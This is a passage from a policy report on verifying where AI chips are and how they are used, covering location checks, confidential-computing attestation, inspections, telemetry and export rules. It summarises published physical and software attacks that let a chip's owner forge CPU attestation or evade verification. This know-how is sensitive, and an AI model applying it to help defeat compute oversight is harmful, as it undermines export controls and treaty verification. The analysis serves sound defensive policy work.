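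Supporters also disagree with opponents about the effect on sales. On 18 June 2026, six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. Perlo reports that they predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, because sellers and customers could be more confident that they were obeying the rules.

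These companies could gain business from a mandate. One of them, GeoComply, already checks customers' locations for Amazon Prime Video, the BBC and the betting company FanDuel. NVIDIA has the opposite interest because it makes money from selling chips, and it has long argued for looser export controls. No government mandate to track AI chips has taken effect yet, so neither side can cite sales made under one.

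Supporters' best answer to the kill-switch objection is that reporting a location and disabling a chip are separate functions. A timed ping contains no command to shut the chip down. If an attacker or a software fault produced a false result, it would probably lead to an unnecessary inspection or let a smuggled chip go unnoticed, whereas a fault in a shutdown mechanism could stop a working computer.

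NVIDIA draws a similar distinction in its statement. It supports monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and says that optional features such as a phone's location finder are not hardware backdoors. A compulsory ping falls between the two, because the user would know about it but could not refuse it.

The distinction greatly weakens the kill-switch objection to the current bill, but the objection would still apply to the licensing bill that Foster plans, which would stop some chips from connecting. There is also some doubt about the current bill, because CSIS describes the draft it examined as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process, whereas the sponsors' June text only avoids requiring a kill switch.

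### Which objections depend on the design

Some of these objections apply to any government requirement, while a different design could avoid others.

| Objection | What it applies to | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign buyers distrust an American order | Any US mandate, though probably audits less than software | Lost contracts and switches to other suppliers |
| Compliance slows lawful sales | Any mandate, by different amounts | Cost per chip and time to approve an export |
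| Location does not show who uses a chip | Any check that establishes only location | Past smuggling cases that a location check would have exposed |
| Attackers could steal location records | Any system that collects them, including a register of audits | Independent attempts to break into the records |
| Attackers could enter through the mechanism | Software or hardware on the customer's machine | Published security tests of the software, firmware and updates |
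| The technology is untested | Mainly pings and new hardware | Trials that include attempts to cheat |
| Attackers could shut down chips | Designs that can disable a chip | Attacks on the shutdown command and its keys |
| Chips would run more slowly | Mainly new hardware | Speed and power use with and without it |

Neuffer's criticism of "on-chip mechanisms" applies mostly to the lower half of the table. It fit the bill as introduced better than the version the House committee approved three weeks after his statement, because that version let Commerce choose audits instead. His warning about global trust applies to both versions.

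Researchers could use NVIDIA's new requirement to test that warning. They could compare neoclouds that now have to use Fleet Intelligence with similar customers that do not, and see which group moves more of its orders to other chip makers. Total sales would be a poor measure, because if NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes, another buyer will replace each one that leaves. Records of lost contracts that include the customers' reasons would be more useful. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of tracking from the effects of the new export licences and the limit on Chinese revenue, which arrived at about the same time.

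The security claims are easier to test. Independent researchers could attack the location software, the servers that store its data and the process that delivers updates, then publish what they found and how quickly the company fixed it. Another team could secretly move some chips, or try to answer location checks for them from elsewhere, and count how many the system missed. It would also need to count how many compliant chips the system flagged, because each false alarm takes up a lawful customer's time.

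## Whether the protection holds against the chip's owner

Unlike an outside hacker, a chip's owner can open the server, attach equipment to it, keep it in a laboratory for years and buy another if it breaks. A government that suspects the owner needs protection that withstands all of this, or at least a way to detect tampering afterwards.

### What the makers promise

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who distrust a cloud company's software and administrators but can usually rely on the physical security of its data centres. Nertney and Mandakolathur list restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks among the measures that physically secure a data centre. The operator provides all of these, so a government cannot rely on them if it suspects the operator.

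NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks, attempts to bring back old software or old data, and "basic physical attacks", but not sophisticated physical attacks. One of the company's stated goals is that devices attached to the PCIe link or to the computer's main memory should not leak data or code. NVIDIA controls only part of this, because its GPU encrypts what crosses the PCIe link while the CPU encrypts main memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a security bulletin, puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, the company's protection for virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after one of the attacks it discusses, likewise treats attacks that use a device on the memory connection as out of scope. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper might therefore expect protection that neither CPU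 maker offers.

Some research on workload verification has the same limits. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a system for attesting properties of large generative models. Its threat model excludes tapping the memory connection and physically swapping GPUs, both of which an operator could try in order to evade verification.

### Three kinds of owner

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the security a chip needs depends on whether the adversary is a company, a well-resourced group or a state. The table applies that idea to three owners a verifier might face. The entries are rough, partly because the chipmakers' firmware is closed-source.

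| Protection | Smuggler | Cloud company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's signed firmware and secret key | Probably hold | Probably hold | Uncertain, because a state can afford to ruin many chips |
| Attestation by the CPU | Weak once someone opens the server | Weak once someone opens the server | Weak once someone opens the server |
| Fear of prosecution or lost business | Some effect, if investigators can find the smuggler | Strong | Little effect at home |
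| Staff who might report cheating | Few | Many | Some, at great personal risk |
| Seals, cameras and inspections | None once the chips disappear | Strong, if a regulator requires them | Only if the state agrees to them |

A smuggler who only wants the computing power may not need to defeat the hardware, because they can leave CC mode off and ignore every challenge. The chip's key becomes valuable to a smuggler only if a missing reply would trigger an inspection.

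A cloud company has the skills to attack its own servers but would find it hard to keep the attack secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that somebody has to obtain the equipment, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data. In a large company, these steps would involve several people who could reveal the attack.

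A state can keep its staff quiet and spend years trying to break the protection. It may also have legal power over a supplier. The essay suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that the US government could compel them to hand over keys. The essay calls this speculative, but a country checking American data centres would have to consider it.

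Owners have already removed limits that NVIDIA built into its products. In a September 2026 talk, Krohn (*FACEB13D exploit*, 2026) reported unlocking the full computing performance and all 64 gigabytes of usable memory on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card related to NVIDIA's A100. The card's generation lacks Hopper's protections, so this doesn't show that anyone can extract an H100's key. Still, the case shows that enthusiasts will keep working on a restricted chip long after its maker has moved on to newer products, and a verification scheme would have to last at least as long as the chips do.

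### What the H100 review found

Gu and colleagues examined the six routes between the CPU and the GPU from the position of someone who controls the host.

| Route | Main contents | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Encrypted | Some metadata, which the host could read and alter |
| Memory transfers by the management processor | Encrypted | Timing that might reveal the size of large transfers |
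| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | A sign that a fault had occurred, which is a low risk |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Encrypted | Some queue data and completion signals |
| Commands that erase memory | Signed but readable | The commands and some completion signals |
| The customer's own programs and data | Unknown | Unknown, because parts of CUDA are closed |

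This is a fairly good result for the hospital. The sensitive data stayed encrypted on the routes the researchers could inspect, though someone on the host might learn when the GPU was busy and what kind of management work it was doing.

A verifier has more reason to worry about what the host can alter. Gu and colleagues warn that changes to the exposed metadata might cause the GPU to skip or repeat management commands, which they describe as a partial loss of integrity. This is much less serious than the host being able to choose a program's answer, but a government would want NVIDIA to rule it out before relying on the answer in a dispute. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well as the contents.

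The last route matters most, and only NVIDIA can say with confidence how well it is protected. The tests also used a single H100 with an AMD processor and two driver versions, so they are weak evidence about Blackwell or groups of GPUs.

Traffic between Hopper GPUs working as a group is unencrypted, which is a known weakness. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* describes this as an explicit trade of security for speed, made to meet customer demand. It adds that tapping the connection might slow the machine or corrupt data, so the user might notice. This gives some protection to a user such as a hospital when another company operates the machine, but a company that is both user and operator would have no reason to complain.

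### Attacks on the CPU's half

A GPU's report covers only the GPU, and the CPU has to vouch for everything around it. In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on that half of the system:

- WireTap obtained a signing key from an Intel server with an older type of memory, using less than $1,000 of equipment, according to the *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* essay.
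- Battering RAM defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers with older memory, and KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university behind it, warned that an attacker with access to the motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace.
- TEE.fail extended such attacks to servers with current memory, also for under $1,000, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date.

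TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not extract a key from one. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran without TEE protection. Genuine CPU evidence should have exposed the mismatch. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers explaining that confidential virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system, so anyone who can forge the CPU's evidence can also mislead a verifier about the GPU.

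In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another low-cost physical attack, which can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and forge Intel's attestation evidence. *Mior* (2026), released the same month, described a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can read and change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports.

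The software attack is harder for a verifier to detect because the owner never has to open the server. A seal on the case would stay intact and a camera would record nothing unusual. However, makers can often repair software-level flaws with an update, and a verifier can then refuse reports from machines that haven't installed it.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful forgery looks like a valid report.

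### How the makers replied

AMD said in its bulletin that it does not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel said in its notice that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it can't repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update, and they expect this kind of attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future. They recommended changes to the software that customers run, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive. These changes also would not help when the customer cheats.

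A government therefore shouldn't expect a patch to fix this weakness. The processors now in data centres will have it until their owners replace them, and replacements would help only if they were designed to resist physical attack.

The makers' position is easier to defend for ordinary cloud customers. Guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance stop strangers from attaching equipment to servers in a large provider's data centre. The attacks caused more trouble for blockchain networks, some of which had let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever the machine was. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could take part or added them afterwards.

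Those controls mostly establish who has custody of a machine. Some networks now check that a processor is in a known cloud, and some accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

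An operator's signature reassures a hospital that trusts the operator but gives very little assurance to a government that doesn't. The government would need someone else to vouch for the machine. The essay describes an early version of this, an alliance named Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that specific hardware is under a specific provider's control. According to the essay, visiting processors one by one does not scale. That is a serious problem for an open network but less of one for export-control officials and treaty inspectors, who would expect to visit buildings anyway.

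### Which checks survive a broken CPU

A location check could still work if the GPU itself answers the timed challenge. The check would then depend entirely on the GPU's key, which none of the attacks described here extracted. A forged CPU report wouldn't let a chip in Shenzhen reply to Singapore in 2 ms. The check would fail if it relied on software in the virtual machine to identify the GPU that replied, so its security depends heavily on the details of the firmware.

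Workload verification is much more vulnerable to the owner. Its checking program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the government's only evidence of which program ran is the CPU's attestation. An owner who can forge that attestation can run a different program and sign any answer. Counting operations or recording fingerprints of the weights inside the TEE doesn't help if the owner has faked the TEE itself.

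One remedy is to run the checking program in a building that both sides guard, on machines that the suspect is never alone with. That would work, but it brings back the "trusted cluster" that Shavit proposed and that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. It also covers only checks that can be done after training, because training happens on the suspect's machines.

### When tampering only has to show

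*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. It proposes the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A state could defeat any one of these, but would find it harder to defeat them all without anyone noticing.

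The cheapest way to detect physical tampering with AI chips is a numbered seal across the server's case. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 required access to the inside of the server, so an intact seal that is hard to copy is good evidence that nobody has carried out such an attack since the inspector attached it. Cameras can watch the racks between visits, and surprise inspections could catch an owner with a server open or a cheap copy in place of the real seal.

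Timing is the main weakness. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device can be installed in minutes and runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier equipment slowed the server in a way that someone might notice. If an attacker takes a key, removes the equipment and closes the case, an inspector who arrives a month later may find nothing unusual. Seals therefore have to go on before the owner has any time alone with the server, ideally at the factory. They cannot show what was done to existing chips during the years their owners have already had them.

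Honest repairs also break seals. Hardware faults are common in large clusters, and technicians have to open servers to fix many of them. If repairs had broken 2 per cent of the seals in a fleet, a random sample of 60 servers would include at least one broken seal about 70 per cent of the time, even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would have to witness repairs, or keep recordings of them, before they could treat a broken seal as evidence of cheating.

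*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

### Tying a GPU to its host

TEE.fail describes an attack that uses a borrowed GPU report, so another possible defence is to require evidence that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine.

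*Proof of Cloud*, a paper that shares its name with the witness alliance, proposes part of this. It ties the evidence from a confidential virtual machine to evidence from a separate security chip in the same server, so that an operator can't combine reports from different computers. The paper proves that the design works even if the host's software is malicious, and a version has been built on Intel servers in Google's cloud. But the design is meant to show that a machine is in a data centre where physical attacks won't happen, and a suspect's own data centre doesn't qualify. The design as described also doesn't yet cover the GPU, only the virtual machine.

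SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a network connection. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a genuine server and then sends its encrypted data to a malicious one. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

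A simpler method is for an inspector to visit the server, record the identities of its CPU and GPUs, and seal the case. Later reports would have to show the same combination. This would limit the value of a stolen CPU key, because the key could sign reports for only one registered machine, and a second machine using the same identity would be noticeable. It wouldn't prove that the GPU was still in place, because an owner who had broken the seal could move the GPU and forward the challenges to it. The record is therefore useful only as long as the seal can be relied on.

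### Examining a sample

Inspectors can't open every server in a large fleet, but they don't need to if cheating requires many altered chips. If a fraction *q* of the fleet has been altered and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5 per cent of the chips are altered and 60 are examined at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A secret training run on 20,000 altered chips would use 5 per cent of a fleet of 400,000, so examining 60 chips would probably expose it.

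The formula assumes that an examiner always recognises an altered chip. If the examiner recognises only a fraction *r* of them, *q* becomes *qr*.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one in 60, if examiners recognise all | Chance of finding one in 60, if examiners recognise half | Chips to examine for a 95% chance, if examiners recognise all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 299 |
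| 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 2,995 |

If the alteration leaves no trace, *r* is zero and no number of examinations will detect it. KU Leuven's warning about Battering RAM suggests that this could happen in practice, at least for the CPU and its memory. A seal can raise *r* by showing that somebody opened the case, even when the electronics look untouched.

Sampling also depends on how many servers a cheating owner has to alter. If one stolen CPU key can sign for the whole fleet, the owner needs to open only one server. In a fleet of 400,000 GPUs with eight per server, that is one server in 50,000, and a sample of 60 would find it about once in 800 attempts. Registering each processor and rejecting duplicate identities forces the owner to open many more servers, which makes sampling worthwhile.

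The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, from a complete list, and reach the machines before the owner can replace them. A GPU's signature helps because a substitute can't correctly sign a challenge meant for the chip on the list. Inspectors may have to take some chips apart to examine them properly. Losing 60 chips to check a fleet of 400,000 would be tolerable, but an owner would object to losing 2,995 at every visit.

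### Tests that would settle the matter

Nobody can work out from NVIDIA's documents how long a GPU's secret key would withstand attack by a well-equipped laboratory. The direct way to find out is to pay an independent team to buy several hundred H100s and B200s, spend a year trying to extract a key with the access and budget of an owner, and report whether it succeeded, how many chips it ruined and what each further key cost. The last figure may be the most useful, because an attack that costs $5 million for the first chip and $500 for each additional chip would defeat a scheme that could survive an attack costing $50,000 per chip.

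A successful attack would show that the protection on that model of chip does not hold against its owner. If the attack failed, the result would be less conclusive, since a state might have better equipment, and a rival government would probably want its own laboratory to repeat the work. The team could give NVIDIA the technical details privately and publish only the costs and the outcome, which are all a verifier needs.

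A second test would measure *r*. One team would alter some of a set of servers, and a team of inspectors would try to identify the altered ones without knowing how many there were. The set should include servers that technicians had opened for genuine repairs, because an inspector who flags every repaired machine as altered would be useless in a working data centre.

Certification could make such results comparable. Laboratories working under Common Criteria already rate products such as bank cards by the time, skill and equipment an attack would need, but ANSSI found that no suitable test profile existed for confidential computing in 2025. A profile for verification would have to treat the owner as the attacker, cover the CPU, its memory and the GPU in one evaluation, and allow the laboratory to open the case. A certificate that kept the makers' present exclusions would add little, because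 a processor vulnerable to the physical attacks of 2025 could still be certified.

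## What a verifier learns about the customer

CC mode hides a customer's work from the operator, which removes evidence a verifier might want. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes two restrictions that complicated its tests on B200s. NVIDIA limits fine-grained timing on the GPU, so the usual way to time an operation is unreliable and can even give a negative duration. NVIDIA's profiling tool also stops recording what the GPU is running and for how long. Both restrictions are deliberate, because precise timings can reveal secrets and a profiler could expose the contents of protected memory.

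An attacker who can time every operation while a model runs can count the layers and estimate the size of each one, because large matrices take longer to multiply than small ones. Long patient records also take longer to process, so the attacker might be able to guess which patients have had the most treatment.

Some verification proposals would use the same kinds of measurement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's counters cover operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on its NVLink and PCIe connections. To read them all today, a government would have to ask operators to turn CC mode off or to use developer mode, where the counters still work. A hospital that detected developer mode could refuse to send its records.

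Verification conflicts with customer confidentiality mostly when the GPU's counters are read in detail. To check a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a government needs one total at the end of a training run, while someone trying to reconstruct a model needs separate readings for thousands of short operations. A future GPU could let only the agreed checking program inside the TEE read its counters, but no GPU on sale does this.

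Power readings are available in the meantime. In the Blackwell tests, CC mode did not increase energy use, and a meter on the building's electricity supply works whether CC mode is on or off. An outside observer can therefore still estimate a job's size and duration.

### From a chip's identity to a model's weights

A verifier might pass on what it learns or lose it to hackers, and under a treaty the verifier might be a rival state. The table starts with the least revealing information.

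| What the verifier learns | What a competitor could infer | What a foreign intelligence service could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | How many chips an operator has, from a full list | Which buyers received which shipments |
| Location | Where a rival is expanding | Which buildings to watch or attack |
| Firmware state | Very little | Which machines still have a known flaw |
| Power and utilisation | When a training run started and stopped, and roughly how many chips it used | When a military customer is unusually busy |
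| Operation count | How much computing went into a model | How close another country is to the leading models |
| Workload type | How a rival divides its chips between training and serving customers | Whether a government laboratory has started training AI models |
| Model contents | How to copy the model without paying to train it | How to copy or sabotage it, and what its users have asked |

Which information is most sensitive depends on who gets it. Firmware versions are almost useless to a competitor, but they can show an attacker which machines have unpatched security flaws. Intel's sample attestation token, for example, lists six security advisories that could help someone planning a break-in.

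The information in most of these rows is less sensitive for the hospital than for an AI developer. A record of chip identities or electricity use would reveal very little about the hospital's patients. For a developer, the size and timing of a training run can be commercially sensitive even if nobody sees the model.

Power readings alone can reveal roughly how many chips a training run uses and when it ends. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kilowatts. BLOOM's developers used A100 GPUs, which have a rated power of 400 watts, so an observer who knew the model of chip could have estimated that the run used about 375. When the power drops and stays low, the run has probably ended, and a competitor can start guessing when the model will be released.

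Details that seem harmless separately can also be revealing together. Take the developer that used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model with 400 billion parameters. A rival that learned both figures could use the rule of six operations per parameter per token to work out the amount of training data:

6 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>

That is 25 trillion tokens. Developers run experiments to find a good balance between model size and training data, and the rival would get the result without running any.

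### Recognising training from outside

Workload type is attractive to check because a verifier might be able to identify it without seeing the customer's code. The usual evidence is the 95 per cent accuracy figure, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits to Lennart Heim and colleagues, who studied what cloud companies could report to regulators. The classifiers that reached this accuracy were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a research computing cluster.

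The classifiers used core utilisation and memory traffic from individual machines, as well as the cluster's power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on disguised jobs, and their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several cloud companies. For these reasons, Ansari rates the method as ready for cooperative clouds but says that a version that can withstand cheating needs more engineering.

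Even in a cooperative cloud, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 500 are AI training, and the classifier identifies 95 per cent of each type correctly. It flags 475 training jobs, but it also flags 475 of the other 9,500, so half of its flags are wrong. Each false alarm could lead an inspector to ask a weather forecaster or a drug company for details of confidential work. The real share of wrong flags could be higher or lower, because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed training runs from false alarms. For detection from power readings alone, Ansari found no published study of the false-alarm rate.

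Training methods have also changed since researchers collected such datasets. In reinforcement learning, much of the time goes to generating answers, which looks like serving customers, and only some to updating weights. The datasets would need to include examples of this before a government could rely on a classifier trained on them.

More detailed signals might help a verifier classify a job. RAND researchers have suggested measuring the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. But that would probably require the counters that CC mode turns off, so a confidential job would be harder to classify than an ordinary one.

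The label "training" reveals much less than the readings behind it. An operator could therefore run an agreed classifier on its own site and send the government only the labels. This would protect the customer, but the government would have to trust the operator not to feed the classifier false readings.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Most telemetry (automatic readings from machines) currently goes to operators and their suppliers. The agent for Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, is a useful example because its code is public and foreign neoclouds will soon have to use the service.

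The agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error messages (NVIDIA, 2026). It also monitors the host's processor, memory, disk and network use, its drivers, and its containers, the packages in which customers often run software. It can read a machine's unique identifiers and network interfaces, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide. Judging by field names in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the service stores the locations of machines and compute zones.

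This covers the first four rows of the table of disclosures. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude prompts and model weights. Container details could still reveal something about a job if they included the names that customers give their software.

Operators can choose how often the agent collects data. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations sets the interval to two minutes, which is far too long to reveal the size of a model's layers but short enough to show when a training run starts, fails or finishes. The same sample turns off a component that, judging by its name, collects profiling data, so operators can apparently have the agent collect more detail.

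NVIDIA's *Settings* page lists a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change. At one reading every two minutes, a year of data would include about 263,000 readings of each quantity, enough to reconstruct when a developer trained each of its models that year.

Organisations other than the operator and NVIDIA may also see the data. NVIDIA's documentation describes a way to share data between organisations, which could be useful for an audit. NVIDIA separately collects what it calls anonymous information about faults from all its users, to help predict failures. An AI developer that rents machines from a neocloud may not have a say in any of this, because the neocloud installs the agent.

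A US government demand for the records would probably succeed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department inspect and subpoena business records, and NVIDIA is an American company. An addendum to NVIDIA's cloud agreement sets rules for handling personal data in content that customers upload, but these rules wouldn't normally cover a GPU's temperature or location. A foreign operator should therefore assume that the US government can get any records NVIDIA has kept.

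Keeping data for a shorter time would reduce this risk if NVIDIA also deleted its copies. But an auditor who wants to know where a chip was in March needs the records from March. An operator can also stop the agent from sending data by using its command for leaving the service, although a neocloud that did so would break NVIDIA's new requirement.

The service's attestation feature also works only on machines with CC mode off. A neocloud that rented confidential machines to hospitals might be able to send NVIDIA the machines' power readings, but the service would not give NVIDIA signed proof of which GPUs they contained. The hospitals could still check the GPUs through NVIDIA's attestation service. Unless NVIDIA extends the feature to CC mode, its anti-smuggling requirement could give neoclouds a reason not to offer that mode.

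### When a cloud company cannot see its customer

Governments increasingly expect cloud companies to know who is using their chips, and sometimes what for. Confidential computing makes this harder, because a company that has promised not to look at its customers' work has fewer ways to find out.

For years, American export controls did not require cloud providers to check on their customers. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

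BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, largely closes this route. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such companies on this scale after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

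Under the rule, a combined "total processing performance" above 12 million is significant. A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, just under the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

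Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that data centres are counted together if they are linked to share work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres without any of them reaching the limit. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because training needs fast links between chips, but it could work well for running finished models.

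Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they could face restrictions on future exports.

The licence requirement depends on what the company "knows". Under American export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts is evidence of that awareness. A cloud company therefore can't protect itself just by offering CC mode and asking no questions. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks on who indirectly owns or controls them.

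Much of this work doesn't require access to the customer's data.

| What a provider can check | Possible with CC mode on? | How a customer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer is on a blacklist | Yes | Use a new company |
| Who owns the customer and who pays | Yes | Work through an intermediary |
| How many chips it rents, and for how long | Yes | Rent from several providers |
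| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Disguise the job |
| Code, data and model | No, unless the customer agrees to a check | Give misleading answers or refuse |

Malaysia's government is relying partly on customers' names to screen them. It is advising the country's data centres not to host or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Names are easy to check against a list, but a newly formed company won't be on it.

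A case in the Malaysian state of Johor shows why ownership and intermediaries matter more. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. If Speedmatrix ran the machines itself, YTL probably could not have read their memory even with CC mode off. Asking who was paying Speedmatrix would have been more useful.

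Billing records can also help check how much computing customers do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a regulatory limit. An H100 running at full speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company might warn a regulator when a customer reached 14 million. The company would not have to look at the customer's code. However, a customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several companies.

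CC mode is a bigger obstacle where the rule depends on the type of work. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese retailer could use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to suggest products to shoppers without this licence, but would need it to train a chatbot on them. The two workloads can be hard to tell apart from outside, because modern recommender systems often use the same kind of neural network as language models.

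A provider could ask a retail customer to run agreed recommender software and prove it by attestation. This would show which program was running without exposing the customer's sales data. But if the program were flexible enough to train other models, the provider would also need assurance about the data going into it. Without that, the provider would be relying on the customer's word, backed by a contract and whatever it could infer from power use and network traffic.

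### How several harmless answers reveal a secret

A verifier can learn less about a customer by asking whether a specific claim is true instead of collecting the underlying data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining detailed records from many chips into a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without giving the exact number. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the government would learn whether the developer had complied and very little else.

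This protection fails if the government can keep changing *X*. Suppose it knows that a run used between zero and 16 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the true number is 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It can halve the range with each question.

| Was the total below... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>? | Yes | 0 to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>? | No | 4 to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
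| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>? | No | 6 to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>? | Yes | 6 to 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Four answers have reduced the range to a sixteenth of its original size. Since *k* answers reduce it by a factor of 2<sup>*k*</sup>, ten more would reveal the total to within about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, an error of less than 0.02 per cent. The same method would work for the number of parameters or the length of the run.

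Limiting the number of questions would limit what a verifier can learn about the customer. The developer can enforce a limit because it holds the records and can refuse to load them into the checking program again. But a refusal could look like an admission of guilt, so the agreement has to say in advance how many questions each run must answer and what they are. A limit per government would not be enough, since five friendly governments with three questions each could share 15 answers.

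Even when each question is proper, the answers together can reveal more than any one of them does alone. A developer might tell the European Union that a model used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and tell another government that it used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. Anyone who sees both answers knows the total to within a factor of ten. Having two rules makes this disclosure unavoidable, though developers can probably tolerate it.

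### Keeping other information to a minimum

Adding customers' figures together can hide each customer's share if there are enough customers, but a change in the total can still reveal what one of them used. Suppose a neocloud reports that its customers used 900,000 chip-hours in May and 650,000 in June. If one developer left at the end of May and nobody else changed their use, that developer used 250,000 chip-hours in May. Some cloud companies rent most of their chips to one customer, so the total reveals almost as much as that customer's own bill. Totals also can't be used to enforce a limit on each model, because ten small training runs and one large run can produce the same number.

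A government could ask only whether a chip is located outside the countries of concern. But the servers that time the chip's replies have more precise information about its location. To keep that information private, they would have to discard the times after each check or process them in a TEE. An export licence may already give the government the data centre's address, so the main benefit would be that a hacker who broke into the system would not find a list of exact locations.

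The choice of attestation service affects who gets these records. A government or operator that checks reports itself avoids sending each chip's identity to NVIDIA's remote service. Some information could still reach NVIDIA, because a normal query to check whether a certificate has been revoked includes its serial number. Downloading the full list of revoked certificates would avoid this, if NVIDIA offered one.

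Two rival states could also jointly run a service that compares signed reports with a register of chips and tells both governments only how many chips passed. It would identify a chip only if that chip failed repeatedly, because inspectors would then need to find it. The machines holding the register would be an obvious target for spies, so both sides would want their own staff and security experts there.

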